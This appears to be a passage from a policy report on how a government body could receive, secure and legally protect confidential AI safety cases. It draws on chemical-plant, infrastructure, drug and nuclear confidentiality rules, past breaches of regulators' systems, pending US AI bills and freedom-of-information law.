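The US chemical-plant security programme, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards, came closer to requiring a safety case. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, ran it. Companies first reported their holdings of certain chemicals in a survey called a Top-Screen. If CISA judged a site to be high-risk, the company had to assess its vulnerabilities and write a security plan. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025), a study for the research organisation RAND, describes 18 standards that set out what security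 had to achieve and left the method to the company. Each company therefore had to explain why its measures were enough, and officials had to judge the explanation.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Chemical-terrorism vulnerability information* (2024) protects the assessments and plans, as well as the government's letters and inspection records about them. These government documents are easy to forget, but a regulator's list of the faults in a plan can be as useful to an attacker as the plan itself.

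Federal employees may read chemical-terrorism vulnerability information when their duties require it. Contractors, company staff, and state and local officials may read it when they need it for approved security work. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can also require a background check or restrict a document to particular people. According to DHS's *Sharing Chemical-terrorism Vulnerability Information (CVI)*, every authorised user has an identification number. A holder should ask for this number before sharing anything and can confirm it with a help desk.

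Each page has the name of the category at the top and a warning at the bottom. Anyone who receives an unmarked page must mark it and tell the sender. The rule also covers information passed on in conversation. A violation can lead to a civil penalty, an order to retrieve the material, or disciplinary action against a federal employee, but the rule itself does not set a prison term.

The Department of Homeland Security could use a plant's security plan to inspect the site and take enforcement action, but the files were largely closed to everyone else. In an enforcement case, a judge could let the government replace a sensitive passage with a summary, or with an admission of the facts the passage would tend to prove, if the defendant could still prepare a defence. In unrelated lawsuits, nobody could get the material unless the Secretary of Homeland Security allowed it, so a neighbour suing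 over a chemical spill could not normally have obtained the plant's security plan. Under similar rules, a regulator could hold an AI developer to what it wrote in its safety case, and the developer would not normally have to give the document to other litigants.

Congress let the programme's authority expire on 28 July 2023. Since then, CISA has been unable to require companies to report chemicals, submit information or carry out their security plans. But it still had the files. The regulation requires the department to destroy protected information it no longer needs, subject to the law on preserving federal records. CISA says it will follow up with facilities if Congress revives the programme, which may explain why it kept the files.

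It is less clear whether the old promise of confidentiality still holds. *ChemLock and Chemical-Terrorism Vulnerability Information*, a specialist blog post by Coyle, says that a statute authorised the protection "while the CFATS program was in effect". The Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) regulations were still in the eCFR in August 2026, and CISA still describes the limits on access as binding. But a regulation is easier to challenge once its statute has expired, and companies cannot take back the descriptions of weaknesses they have already submitted. If a law on AI safety cases has an expiry date, the duties to protect and eventually destroy the submissions should continue after that date.

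### Infrastructure files that regulators may not use

Congress took a different approach in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. It wanted the owners of power grids, pipelines and similar systems to tell the government about weaknesses in those systems, but expected them to withhold this information if regulators or litigants could use it. Information accepted under the Act becomes Protected Critical Infrastructure Information.

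Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Protected Critical Infrastructure Information* (2024), a company voluntarily submits information to CISA's programme office, with a statement that it expects protection and a signed certificate that the information is not customarily public. Protection starts on receipt. The office has 30 days to acknowledge the submission and gives it a tracking number. If the office finds that the material does not qualify, it asks whether the company wants it returned, destroyed or kept without protection. Protection for accepted material has no fixed expiry date and ends only if the company requests this in writing or the office finds that the information was already public when submitted.

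The office marks accepted documents as exempt from public-records laws and warns of criminal and administrative penalties. Federal employees can read them for security purposes. State and local officials normally need an agreement with the office first, and contractors' employees must sign non-disclosure agreements. CISA runs background checks "to the extent practicable" and can waive them in an emergency, a looser rule than the nuclear one. A federal employee who knowingly discloses the information without authority faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and must be fired. If any other recipient misuses the information, the office can bar them from receiving more.

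The protection also covers the company's identity. More unusually, it restricts how officials may use the contents. No agency may use them for any "collateral regulatory purpose" without written consent from both the programme manager and the company. Nobody, including a private litigant, may use them directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's consent. The government can still issue a public warning if it protects the source. It can also disclose the material for criminal investigations, and to Congress, congressional auditors and the department's inspector general.

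Suppose Heron's developer reported a gap in its monitoring under a scheme like this. Officials could warn other developers about the gap but could not give the report to the Commerce Department to justify taking Heron offline. That restriction might suit a body that only tests models and gives advice, as CAISI and UK AISI do. A body that decides whether a model may be released could not work under it, because it would have to ignore the documents it had asked for. The existing scheme also would not cover compulsory submissions to the department, since information counts as voluntary only if the department has not used legal authority to obtain it.

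The Act restricts how a company's submission can be used, but it does not make the underlying facts secret. Another agency can still find them independently, for instance through its own inspection. A company therefore cannot hide a problem by reporting it to CISA, although it can keep the report itself from being used as evidence.

### Drug applications

Drug companies give the FDA trial results, formulas and manufacturing methods because they cannot sell a new drug without its approval. The rules on these files mainly protect companies from their competitors. Before approval, the FDA normally will not confirm that an application exists unless the company has already made that public. After approval, it publishes summaries of the evidence on safety and effectiveness and many of its reviewers' assessments, but still withholds manufacturing methods and exact formulas.

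FDA reviewers read the files as part of their work, and the agency can bring in outside advisers as temporary government employees. The pages don't carry a security marking like the one on nuclear files. A company can designate passages as confidential, but the FDA decides for itself whether to release them when somebody requests the records. The designation expires ten years after submission. Disclosing a trade secret from a file is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison. A broader law on trade secrets held by the government also requires that federal employees convicted under it be dismissed.

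The FDA can use everything in a drug application to refuse approval, demand more trials or change the instructions for use, and it can rely on the file later when it withdraws a drug. But for five years after it approves a new active ingredient, it generally cannot accept an application for a generic copy that relies on the first company's data. The rules therefore protect the commercial value of the evidence as well as its secrecy, without preventing the FDA from acting on a danger.

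Drug regulators can also publish much of their reasoning after a decision without exposing the trade secrets behind it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA) publishes more of the clinical evidence than the FDA does. But a regulator can change what it keeps confidential after companies have submitted their files. The FDA long kept most of its letters refusing approval confidential, and in 2025 it began to publish them with trade secrets removed. An AI developer would want to know which parts of its submission a later administrator could release.

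### Four breaches

Penalties for disclosure deter employees and contractors more than they deter foreign hackers. Between 2016 and 2025, intruders broke into the systems of CISA and at least three other public institutions that held confidential filings.

In January 2024, six months after the chemical programme's authority expired, an intruder entered CISA's Chemical Security Assessment Tool, the system through which companies had submitted their files. CISA (2024) dates the intrusion to 23–26 January. The intruder exploited flaws in an Ivanti remote-access product. On 19 January, CISA had ordered other federal agencies to protect themselves against these flaws. CISA says it rapidly complied with its own order, but Senator Charles Grassley complained a year later that it had not explained what else it had done to protect its systems.

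The system held surveys of chemical holdings, vulnerability assessments and site security plans. It also held personal data on 506,191 people whom companies had submitted for vetting against terrorism databases, according to a notice to Congress reproduced in Grassley (2025). CISA had encrypted the personal data. Copies of the keys were in the same environment, but CISA believed that the intruder could not have seen them. It found no evidence of theft, although according to the notice, poor visibility inside the "antiquated" system meant it "cannot disprove access or exfiltration with a high degree of confidence". CISA's later letter to Grassley reported no sign that anyone had improperly accessed or removed records, and left out the warning about visibility.

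CISA took two systems offline. *CISA confirms hackers may have accessed data from chemical facilities* says that The Record first reported the incident in March. CISA wrote to the affected facilities on 20 June, almost five months after the intrusion. A company whose security plan had leaked would have spent those months guarding its site as the plan described. The Department of Homeland Security rated the risk to the people in the database as moderate, and had not identified the intruder when it notified Congress in April 2024.

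The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, receives company filings through an online system called EDGAR. In 2016, hackers exploited a weakness in the part of EDGAR that let companies practise submitting documents. Some companies had put their real, unpublished earnings into these test filings. Traders working with the hackers bought and sold shares using this information before at least 157 earnings announcements and made at least $4.1 million.

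In one case that US prosecutors described, a company uploaded a test filing to the SEC at 3:32 pm one day in May, and hackers stole it six minutes later. A trader bought about $2.4 million of the company's shares before the market closed at 4:00. The company announced its results at 4:02, and the trader made more than $270,000. The SEC fixed the flaw in 2016 but told the public about the intrusion only in September 2017, after it learned that traders might have profited. In January 2019, it brought civil charges against nine defendants, and prosecutors charged two Ukrainian men with hacking offences.

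The European Medicines Agency announced in December 2020 that it had suffered a cyberattack while assessing the first Covid-19 vaccines. The intruders had obtained documents submitted by Pfizer and BioNTech, and Moderna said the intruders had also seen some of its documents. The agency traced the breach to a single IT application. The Dutch newspaper *De Volkskrant* later reported, citing unnamed people close to the investigation, that Russian hackers had exploited a flaw in the agency's two-step login and that Chinese spies had broken in separately.

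The EMA still recommended the Pfizer vaccine that month despite the theft, but in January 2021 stolen documents and emails appeared online. The EMA said that somebody had altered some of the correspondence in ways that could damage trust in vaccines. The agency then had to explain which parts were misleading without publishing every confidential original. A stolen safety case could cause the same problem. If somebody altered a few lines in a developer's list of doubts, the developer could refute them convincingly only by releasing the real list.

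In August 2025 the administrative office of the US federal courts said it was strengthening protection for sensitive documents after "sophisticated and persistent" attacks on its electronic case-management system. Politico reported that the attackers might have exposed sealed records, including the identities of confidential informants, and had used weaknesses known since an earlier breach in 2020. The New York Times reported evidence that Russia was at least partly responsible. Several courts responded by taking sealed filings off the ordinary electronic system and accepting them on paper.

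The courts had already tried a version of this remedy in January 2021, when they began to require paper or a secure physical device for "highly sensitive" documents, which staff then kept on stand-alone computers. But they applied the label narrowly, and many sealed documents stayed in the main system, so the stricter procedure could not protect them in 2025. The SEC's test filings were exposed for a similar reason, since a system for practice submissions was not supposed to contain anything valuable.

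All four institutions kept confidential material on systems that intruders could reach through a network. The nuclear rules would not allow safeguards information on such a system unless the NRC had specifically approved its security. This favours the older, slower methods but doesn't prove that they work. A locked container does little against a dishonest reader, and the NRC might never learn that an authorised person had copied a page by hand.

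### What made security regimes work

Mitch and colleagues compared seven American regimes that make companies protect dangerous material or sensitive data, including those for nuclear plants, chemical sites and health records. They studied the companies' security rather than how regulators protect their own files, so their findings apply only by analogy to a body receiving safety cases. They lacked the data to say which regime produced the best security, but they could describe where companies complied and where they did not.

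Regimes worked better when they had clear requirements, independent checks, penalties or rewards that companies took seriously, and a capable body with legal authority. The electricity industry shows why legal authority matters. Its standards were voluntary for years, and some companies did not fully follow them. In 2005 Congress gave the industry's standards body the power to penalise violators, which the body had requested.

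Independent checks exposed problems that companies had not reported. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but a sample of audits in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as multifactor authentication. The health department also relied largely on self-assessments in the early years of its rules on medical records, then found widespread non-compliance when it started to audit a sample of organisations. Poor outside checks can also miss problems. Some scanning tools used to certify payment-card companies did not detect known vulnerabilities.

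Staffing also mattered. Between 2010 and 2023 the health department's investigative staff fell by 30%, to 60 people at one point, while complaints and breaches rose. The federal programme that approves cloud services became so slow that some agencies used services it had not approved. If a body receiving safety cases had too few readers, its secure route could similarly become so slow that officials shared submissions by easier ones.

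Mitch and colleagues also credit two design principles. Regulators adjusted their demands to each organisation's risk and resources, and they consulted the industry before and after setting requirements. Inspectors often acted as advisers, and most regimes gave a company time to correct a fault before punishing it. This may have made companies more willing to cooperate, though the study does not measure how much.

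Governments do not always apply these lessons to themselves. CISA itself assessed the chemical system before authorising its use, and later could not tell whether anyone had taken files from it. The nuclear rules presume that police and other law enforcement agencies have adequate procedures. If self-certification was unreliable for defence contractors and hospitals, there is little reason to expect it to work better for a public office that holds their secrets.

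### Where the comparison with AI fails

The older regimes supervise far more companies than a frontier AI regulator would. The rules on medical records cover more than a million organisations, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. Mitch and colleagues see this small number as an advantage, because a regulator can work closely with each company. It also makes slow handling practical. An official could deliver a dozen submissions by hand, which would have been much harder with thousands of chemical-plant files.

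But frontier AI has so few developers that leaving out company names, as the infrastructure scheme and California's annual summary do, may not be enough to keep them anonymous. A reader might identify the company from the kind of model or the month of the incident. If the files were all kept in a single store, one successful intrusion could also expose the secrets of nearly the whole industry.

There are also few people who can judge a safety case, and many of them have worked for a developer or may want to. The nuclear background check screens for people who are untrustworthy or have criminal records. It might not identify an honest reviewer who later joins a competitor and still remembers what they read.

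A stolen AI safety case could be misused faster than a stolen nuclear security plan. A thief with a nuclear plant's security plan still has to reach the plant and get past its guards, but someone with a description of a working bypass for Heron's filters could try it from another country within minutes. A model available online has no close equivalent to the guards and fences that give a nuclear regulator time to respond to a leak.

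AI also changes faster than these regimes were built to handle. The government's cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants went more than a decade without a review or update, and some companies said it no longer applied to them. The FDA aims to complete a standard review of a new drug within about ten months of accepting the application for filing. About three weeks after releasing Fable 5 in June 2026, Anthropic had trained a new filter for the model. A June submission describing the model's safeguards would have been partly out of date in July, and a reviewer working at the FDA's pace could have finished long after the developer had changed the system.

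The SEC breach suggests that documents with such a short life need as much protection as others. In the case that prosecutors described, the stolen earnings were valuable for less than half an hour, which was long enough to exploit them. Even for the parts of Heron's file that do age, when a secret loses its value matters less than how quickly the receiving body can notice a theft and tell the developer. If the body took five months, as CISA did, the developer might not learn of the leak until it had retired the filter, or until attackers had been getting past the filter for five months.

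## Where in government should the body sit, and what powers does it need?

By early December 2026, members of the US Congress had made three serious proposals for regulating frontier AI. All three would place the regulator in the Commerce Department, according to Hashim, Irwin and Ford's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), but they differ on what it could do with the information it received. A body that only reads safety cases needs secure rooms and good engineers. If it can keep a model off the market, it also needs legal authority, a fair procedure, and some protection from the politicians and companies who will try to influence it.

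### Three separate powers

A receiving body could have the power to require a submission, demand more information, and stop a model. Governments already grant these powers separately, though people often call them all "oversight".

The power to require submissions determines whether and when a file arrives. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) has this power for summaries and incident reports, but UK AISI does not have it. With this power alone, a body receives only what the developer chose to write.

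The power to demand more evidence lets a reviewer check the developer's claims. Suppose the developer of Heron, the hypothetical model, claims in its safety case that staff examine every misuse alert within an hour. A reviewer with this power could ask for a month of alert records and interview the night shift. Without it, the reviewer could only note that the claim lacks support. The EU's AI Office has this power, but Cal OES does not.

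The power to stop a model takes several forms, which differ mainly in what happens if officials do nothing. Under a licensing system, the model stays off the market until officials approve it. If officials can only issue an order against a model, the developer may release it unless officials act in time. If they need a court order, the developer may release the model at any time before a judge grants one.

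These defaults affect how much a safety case can achieve. A licence gives legal force to the reviewer's starting assumption that the system is unsafe, so Heron stays off the market if its safety case is unconvincing. Under the other two arrangements, officials have to show that Heron is dangerous, and a weak safety case does not show that.

### Should the reader of the file also be able to stop the model?

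A body with all three powers could treat a refusal to answer as a reason to withhold approval. It would rarely need to go to court for Heron's alert records, because the developer would want to hand them over. The FDA has this kind of leverage over drug companies. The body would also have the developer's full argument when it decided. The Commerce Department had no right to such an argument when it acted against Anthropic's models in June 2026.

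The main drawback would be a loss of candour, because the developer's lawyers would probably edit the list of remaining doubts before the body received it. The body would also have a stake in defending its own decisions. Officials who had approved Heron might be slow to accept later evidence against the safety case, since that would mean admitting they had missed something.

In American aviation, one agency collects pilots' reports of their own mistakes and another enforces the rules. Pilots were reluctant to report mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could suspend their licences. Since 1976 they have been able to report to NASA, which removes identifying details before it shares the lessons. The FAA does not use these reports to punish pilots, except in cases of accidents or crimes. The scheme suits incident reports better than safety cases. NASA can remove a pilot's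 name from a report about a missed altitude, but an informed reader would recognise a frontier developer from its safety case. A safety case also gives the public little protection if nobody may act on it.

OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a less complete separation. CAISSI (called by its old name, CAISI, in this and several other proposals) would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend changes, but could not approve or block their release. That decision would stay with the developer, which would have to publish the findings and explain how it had responded. OpenAI argues that developers should remain responsible for their own decisions, that a new institution should take on duties gradually, and that evaluation should not depend on a "single institutional gatekeeper". OpenAI would benefit commercially from a regulator that could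 not delay its products.

CAISI would have a legal deadline for each evaluation. If it missed the deadline, even for lack of staff or hardware, the developer could release the model without penalty. The Institute for Security and Technology objects in *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) that the evaluation requirement therefore binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A government could weaken the requirement by underfunding the centre.

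Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, would protect candour by limiting how disclosures can be used instead of separating the offices. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* would penalise developers for knowingly false statements in their filings, but never for a truthful disclosure alone. Officials could still investigate what they had read. If Heron's developer admitted a gap in its monitoring, it would not be fined for the admission, but it might have to close the gap before release. This seems to suit safety cases better than complete separation, because officials can act on the danger without punishing the developer for describing it. However, a developer that mainly fears delay would still have a reason to disclose less.

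If a legislature gives receipt and enforcement to different offices, it still needs an exception for emergencies. ARI would require examiners to immediately report any imminent risk of severe harm that existing rules did not cover, and such a report could support an emergency order. Without a similar duty, a reviewer could find a serious danger in Heron's file and be legally unable to tell the office that could stop the release.

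### What the American proposals would do

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the Act defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would receive safety frameworks, audit reports, and confidential reports on incidents and catastrophic risks. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the Under Secretary would also get the full versions of public documents that developers had redacted. These duties are close to those of a body that receives safety cases.

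Under the July bill, independent verification organisations, which are private evaluators licensed by the Under Secretary, would do most of the examining. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, these evaluators would judge whether very large developers' safety practices were adequate, while other large developers would need only a certificate that they had followed their own framework. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development or deployment of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would have to consult the Under Secretary, who would hold the files but could not issue the order. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and the new version sets no binding federal safety standards.

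Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which Targeted News Service dates to 3 December, would create a full licensing system in which developers need approval before releasing an advanced model and private verification organisations do the assessments. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) had already praised the idea of putting "truly independent monitors" inside AI companies.

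The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies to test models before both internal and public use. These evaluators could compare Heron's safety case with what its staff actually do, a stronger form of the power to demand information. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISSI could also hold developers to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

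The sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, present the power to halt a model as narrow. The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) limits it to models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". The power would take effect almost immediately, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. Until then, the Secretary could halt a model with few of the new standards or evaluations to base the decision on, much as in June 2026.

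Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make it much harder to stop a model. The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court and make its own detailed case, separate from anything an evaluator had found. Hashim (2026) reports in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The court would have to weigh the harm a blocking order would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft did not tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available.

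Hashim reads the draft as written by a company that "a capricious executive branch" had targeted. After the export controls of June 2026, Anthropic had good reason to want a judge involved. But a judge with no technical staff would have to assess Heron's safety case from scratch, perhaps while the model was already in use. The safety case would also pass through the federal courts' filing system, which intruders have breached. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said the company would revise the part that overrides state laws and suggested later proposals would address some of the other objections.

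ARI also wants judges involved, but only after officials have acted. An emergency order would take effect immediately and lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. If it did, the order would stay in force while the court considered the request, up to a fixed limit, and the government would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm. ARI would also require each developer to state in its own safety framework when it would stop developing or deploying a model. If officials and the developer disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, further work would halt until they agreed. An ordinary dispute would therefore delay the developer, as it would under a licence.

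| Proposal | Who examines the developer | How government could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| **FRONTIER Act** (July text) | Private evaluators that Commerce licenses | Emergency order by the Commerce Secretary |
| **MONITOR Act** | Private verification organisations | By refusing the approval needed for release |
| **SAFE AI Act** (draft) | Government evaluators inside the companies | Commerce Secretary can block a release or order an emergency halt |
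| **Anthropic's draft** | Private evaluators that certify themselves | Court order, if Commerce persuades a judge |
| **OpenAI's blueprint** | CAISSI, and private assessors that it certifies | CAISSI could only recommend changes |
| **ARI's plan** | Government examiners, possibly joined later by private ones | Emergency order, with a court petition within 72 hours |

### Licences and the largest companies

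Some critics fear that a licensing system would give officials too much discretion. ARI complains that the Trump administration already prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria", and Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise that practice. A statute could improve on the present situation by setting criteria, deadlines and a right of appeal. But it would also make the requirement for permission permanent, and a later administration could use that requirement against companies it disliked.

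Others worry that licensing would protect the largest developers from competition. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate committee that a new agency should license the most capable models, and critics replied that smaller competitors would struggle to afford the process. OpenAI's 2026 blueprint asks for evaluation without an approval requirement and says the rules should not lock "today's industry structure into law".

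Sponsors of these bills try to avoid the problem by covering very few companies. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from Congressman Jay Obernolte's office, a supporter argues that tying the duties to heavy spending on AI research spares smaller firms unnecessary red tape. ARI's plan covers only developers that have started or completed a training run of at least 10²⁶ operations and spent $100 million on training in the past year. But ARI accepts that more efficient methods may let models match the frontier with less training computation, and wants the regulator to adjust the threshold regularly. The July FRONTIER text let the Under Secretary raise its threshold but not lower it, so a capable model that needed less computation could have escaped the rules.

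A narrow scope makes another kind of capture more likely. A regulator that supervises only a handful of companies will learn much of what it knows from them, and may hire from them too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have each published a plan for the federal law that would govern them. In a September 2026 letter published by ARI (2026), a coalition including the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and Consumer Reports urged the Senate to let government, not companies, set the standards and to make independent audits mandatory. The regulator would still need the companies' expertise under these measures, but the companies could no longer set the standards they must meet.

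### Five possible hosts

CAISSI and UK AISI have an advantage as hosts because they already test frontier models. Developers give them early access by agreement, which is some evidence of trust. OpenAI wants Congress to make CAISSI permanent and build on it. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have done the same, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. CAISSI's facilities are less suitable because its remit is to lead unclassified evaluations. OpenAI suggests giving CAISSI its own classified computing or access to another agency's.

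CAISI has no power to compel a developer, and its place in the Commerce Department creates a conflict of interest because the department also promotes American industry. The Atomic Energy Commission had a similar conflict because it both promoted and regulated nuclear power. In 1974, Congress split the commission up and gave regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

In November 2024, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, said a planned bill would make developers' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn UK AISI into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. UK AISI still described itself as a research organisation within the science department when it published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). Making it a regulator would give it a right to see safety cases, and developers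 could no longer withdraw their cooperation at will. But a regulator's decisions must stand up to appeal, and researchers who now help developers find faults would have to collect evidence against those developers. Parliament could avoid some of these problems by letting the institute require and question submissions while another body decided whether to block a model.

An emergency-services office such as Cal OES is used to passing on urgent warnings, so it makes sense as the place to report the theft of a model's weights. But reviewing a safety case takes specialists weeks or months, and the office would have to recruit or borrow those specialists. It would also answer to a governor or minister.

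At the federal level, the Department of Homeland Security does similar work. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) describes a bipartisan bill that would let the department order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Companies would also have to report incidents and build the technical means to obey such an order. The department would then have more legal power than Cal OES, but developers might hesitate to send it their secrets because an intruder entered the chemical-plant system run by one of its agencies in 2024.

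Intelligence agencies have the best secure facilities, and their staff already hold security clearances. Under the June executive order, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) already decides which models count as covered. But an agency that spies on foreign networks has its own uses for what it reads. Heron's file might describe unrepaired flaws in widely used software, and the agency could gain by leaving them unrepaired and using them for spying. Developers with customers and staff abroad would have reason to worry about this, and outsiders would find it hard to check whether it was happening.

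The Energy Department could offer similar security without being a spy agency. Its laboratories work on nuclear weapons and have some of the world's largest computers. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports on a 2025 proposal by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal for a compulsory testing programme there, which would require developers above a computing threshold to submit their models before selling them. The department has less experience than CAISI of testing commercial models, but it could borrow that expertise more easily than CAISI could build a weapons laboratory's security.

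A new independent regulator could have all the legal powers it needed from the start. None of the three main proposals in Congress would create one outside an existing department. The obvious model is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which has a professional staff and several commissioners who serve fixed terms. But a new regulator would need years to build secure offices and to hire and clear staff, and developers would have no record on which to trust it. Formal independence also protects a regulator less than its designers intended. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed an NRC commissioner, Christopher Hanson, who said he had been given no cause.

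Private evaluators might recruit specialists faster than government, and developers already share unpublished material with some of them. ARI thinks government can keep enough expertise but probably cannot examine every developer continuously as the work grows. It also says no healthy market of such evaluators exists yet, although the White House has given developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Each private evaluator would need its own secure storage, so there would be more copies of sensitive material. The lawyer Charlie Bullock expects evaluators to compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point" under Anthropic's draft, which has them certify themselves. Even under stricter rules, private evaluators could only examine developers, and a public body would have to impose any penalty.

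A legislature can fix some of these weaknesses more easily than others. It can give a research agency legal powers and access to another department's secure rooms, but it would have much more difficulty persuading developers and foreign governments to trust an intelligence agency, or attracting AI researchers to an emergency office. That favours CAISSI and UK AISI as hosts, if the law also protects reviewers from pressure by their own government.

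### Protecting the reviewers' independence

CAISSI had little such protection in 2026. In November the Associated Press reported that the White House had become involved in running it (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously to protect current staff, said CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

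A month earlier, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) had relayed a report in The Information about a more formal plan, under which three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House and report to its science and cybersecurity chiefs. A White House official cited poor coordination with the Commerce Department and said the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decision-making on AI.

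Critics told the Associated Press that CAISSI might change or soften its findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that closeness to the president could bring it prominence and money. Neither report shows that anyone altered a finding. An informal reporting line is still a particular problem for a body that holds safety cases. If a White House adviser asked about Heron's weaknesses, the reviewer would have no written rule on whether the adviser needed to know. Developers would also wonder whether political favour affected their reviews.

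CAISSI's leaders have had little job security. The director it hired in April 2026 lost the job within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of its parent institute became acting director. The July FRONTIER text would not have given the new Under Secretary much more protection. It created the post in one line of its definitions, which let the Commerce Secretary fill it without a set process, although other Under Secretaries of Commerce need Senate confirmation. OpenAI wants CAISSI's director to report directly to the Commerce Secretary or another cabinet member. This would give the director more influence within government but no protection from dismissal. A fixed term, with a requirement to give Congress written reasons for ending it early, would at least make interference visible.

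Whoever controls a body's funding can put pressure on it without dismissing anyone. CAISSI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The predecessor of the FRONTIER Act authorised $100 million a year for 2027 to 2029, but the July bill authorised no funding and allowed only very limited fees. Fees from developers would reduce a body's dependence on annual budgets but make it more dependent on the companies it reviews. For private evaluators, ARI proposes sending all fees through a fund that the regulator manages and capping the share of revenue that an evaluator may earn from one developer. The cap could not be very low because there are so few developers. An evaluator with five clients, for example, must get at least a fifth of its income from one of them.

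Low pay would also make reviewers more dependent on developers, because reviewers who expect their next job to come from a developer may hesitate to criticise it. The FRONTIER Act's predecessor would have let CAISSI pay technical experts above the normal federal scale. OpenAI supports similar flexibility and also wants AI researchers to work temporarily in government. They would bring recent knowledge of how frontier models work, but they would come from the companies under review and might soon return to them.

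US law makes it a crime for federal employees to take part in decisions that affect their own finances, unless they have an exemption. Because the AI industry is so small, this law could exclude a reviewer from more than one company's files. For example, someone who still owned OpenAI shares would have a stake in whether a regulator delayed Anthropic's next model. The body could require reviewers to sell their shares before starting work, but shares in a private company can be hard to sell.

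The rules on leaving government are looser. Federal law limits how former officials can lobby the government for a new employer, but it generally does not stop them from working for a rival of a company whose file they have read. ARI would restrict movement in both directions between examiners and the developers they examine, and would rotate examination teams so that examiners did not grow too close to one company. But rotation would weaken secrecy, because each examiner would learn the secrets of several developers instead of one. A waiting period before examiners could join a developer would let some of those secrets go out of date, but it would also deter recruits unless the government paid them while they waited.

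## How can the law keep submissions confidential?

Suppose a journalist asks a receiving body for the safety case for Heron, the hypothetical model. Freedom-of-information laws let anyone request government records without giving a reason. A rival developer could make the same request and would generally have to get the same answer. Unless a listed exemption applied, the body would have to release the safety case, however securely it was stored.

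Some exemptions apply automatically to any record that fits their terms. Others require an official, and perhaps later a court, to decide whether the public interest favours release. A developer cannot be sure how that decision will go when it submits the file.

### A request in the United States

The journalist writes to the Commerce Department, which normally has 20 working days to reply. If it refuses, the journalist can sue, and the department must then justify to a judge what it has withheld. Its main defence would be Exemption 4 of the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that someone outside the government supplied.

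For decades, a company required to give information to the government could usually keep it confidential only by showing that its release would cause substantial competitive harm. That changed after the *Argus Leader*, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Agriculture Department how much each shop had taken in food stamps. The Justice Department's guidance for federal agencies, *Exemption 4 after the Supreme Court's Ruling*, recounts the case. The Agriculture Department named more than 321,000 retailers but withheld the amounts. After a trial, a judge found the feared harm speculative and ordered their release. The department did not plan to appeal, so a grocery trade group took over the case and won in the Supreme Court in 2019, by six votes to three according to SCOTUSblog's *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media*.

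The Court read "confidential" in its ordinary sense of private or secret. Information qualifies at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government received it under an assurance of privacy. Under Exemption 4, Heron's developer would therefore not have to prove that releasing the information would lose it customers. It would have to show that it keeps the information private, so a passage that also appears in its system card would get no protection.

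The Court did not decide whether a government assurance of confidentiality is essential, but the Justice Department advises agencies to look for one, whether stated in a letter, regulation or website notice or implied by a long history of protecting similar records. A new receiving body would have no such history, so it should make the promise in writing before the first submission arrives. If the body gives notice that it intends to publish something, the developer can no longer expect that material to stay secret.

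Exemption 4 protects some parts of the file less well than others. In 2023 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., held that information is not "commercial" merely because disclosing it would have commercial consequences. A transcript of laboratory guidance or a tester's name might therefore fall outside the exemption. The reviewers' criticisms might too, because they come from the government. Officials would have to protect such material under other exemptions, such as the one for internal deliberations, which generally does not cover the reasons for a final decision.

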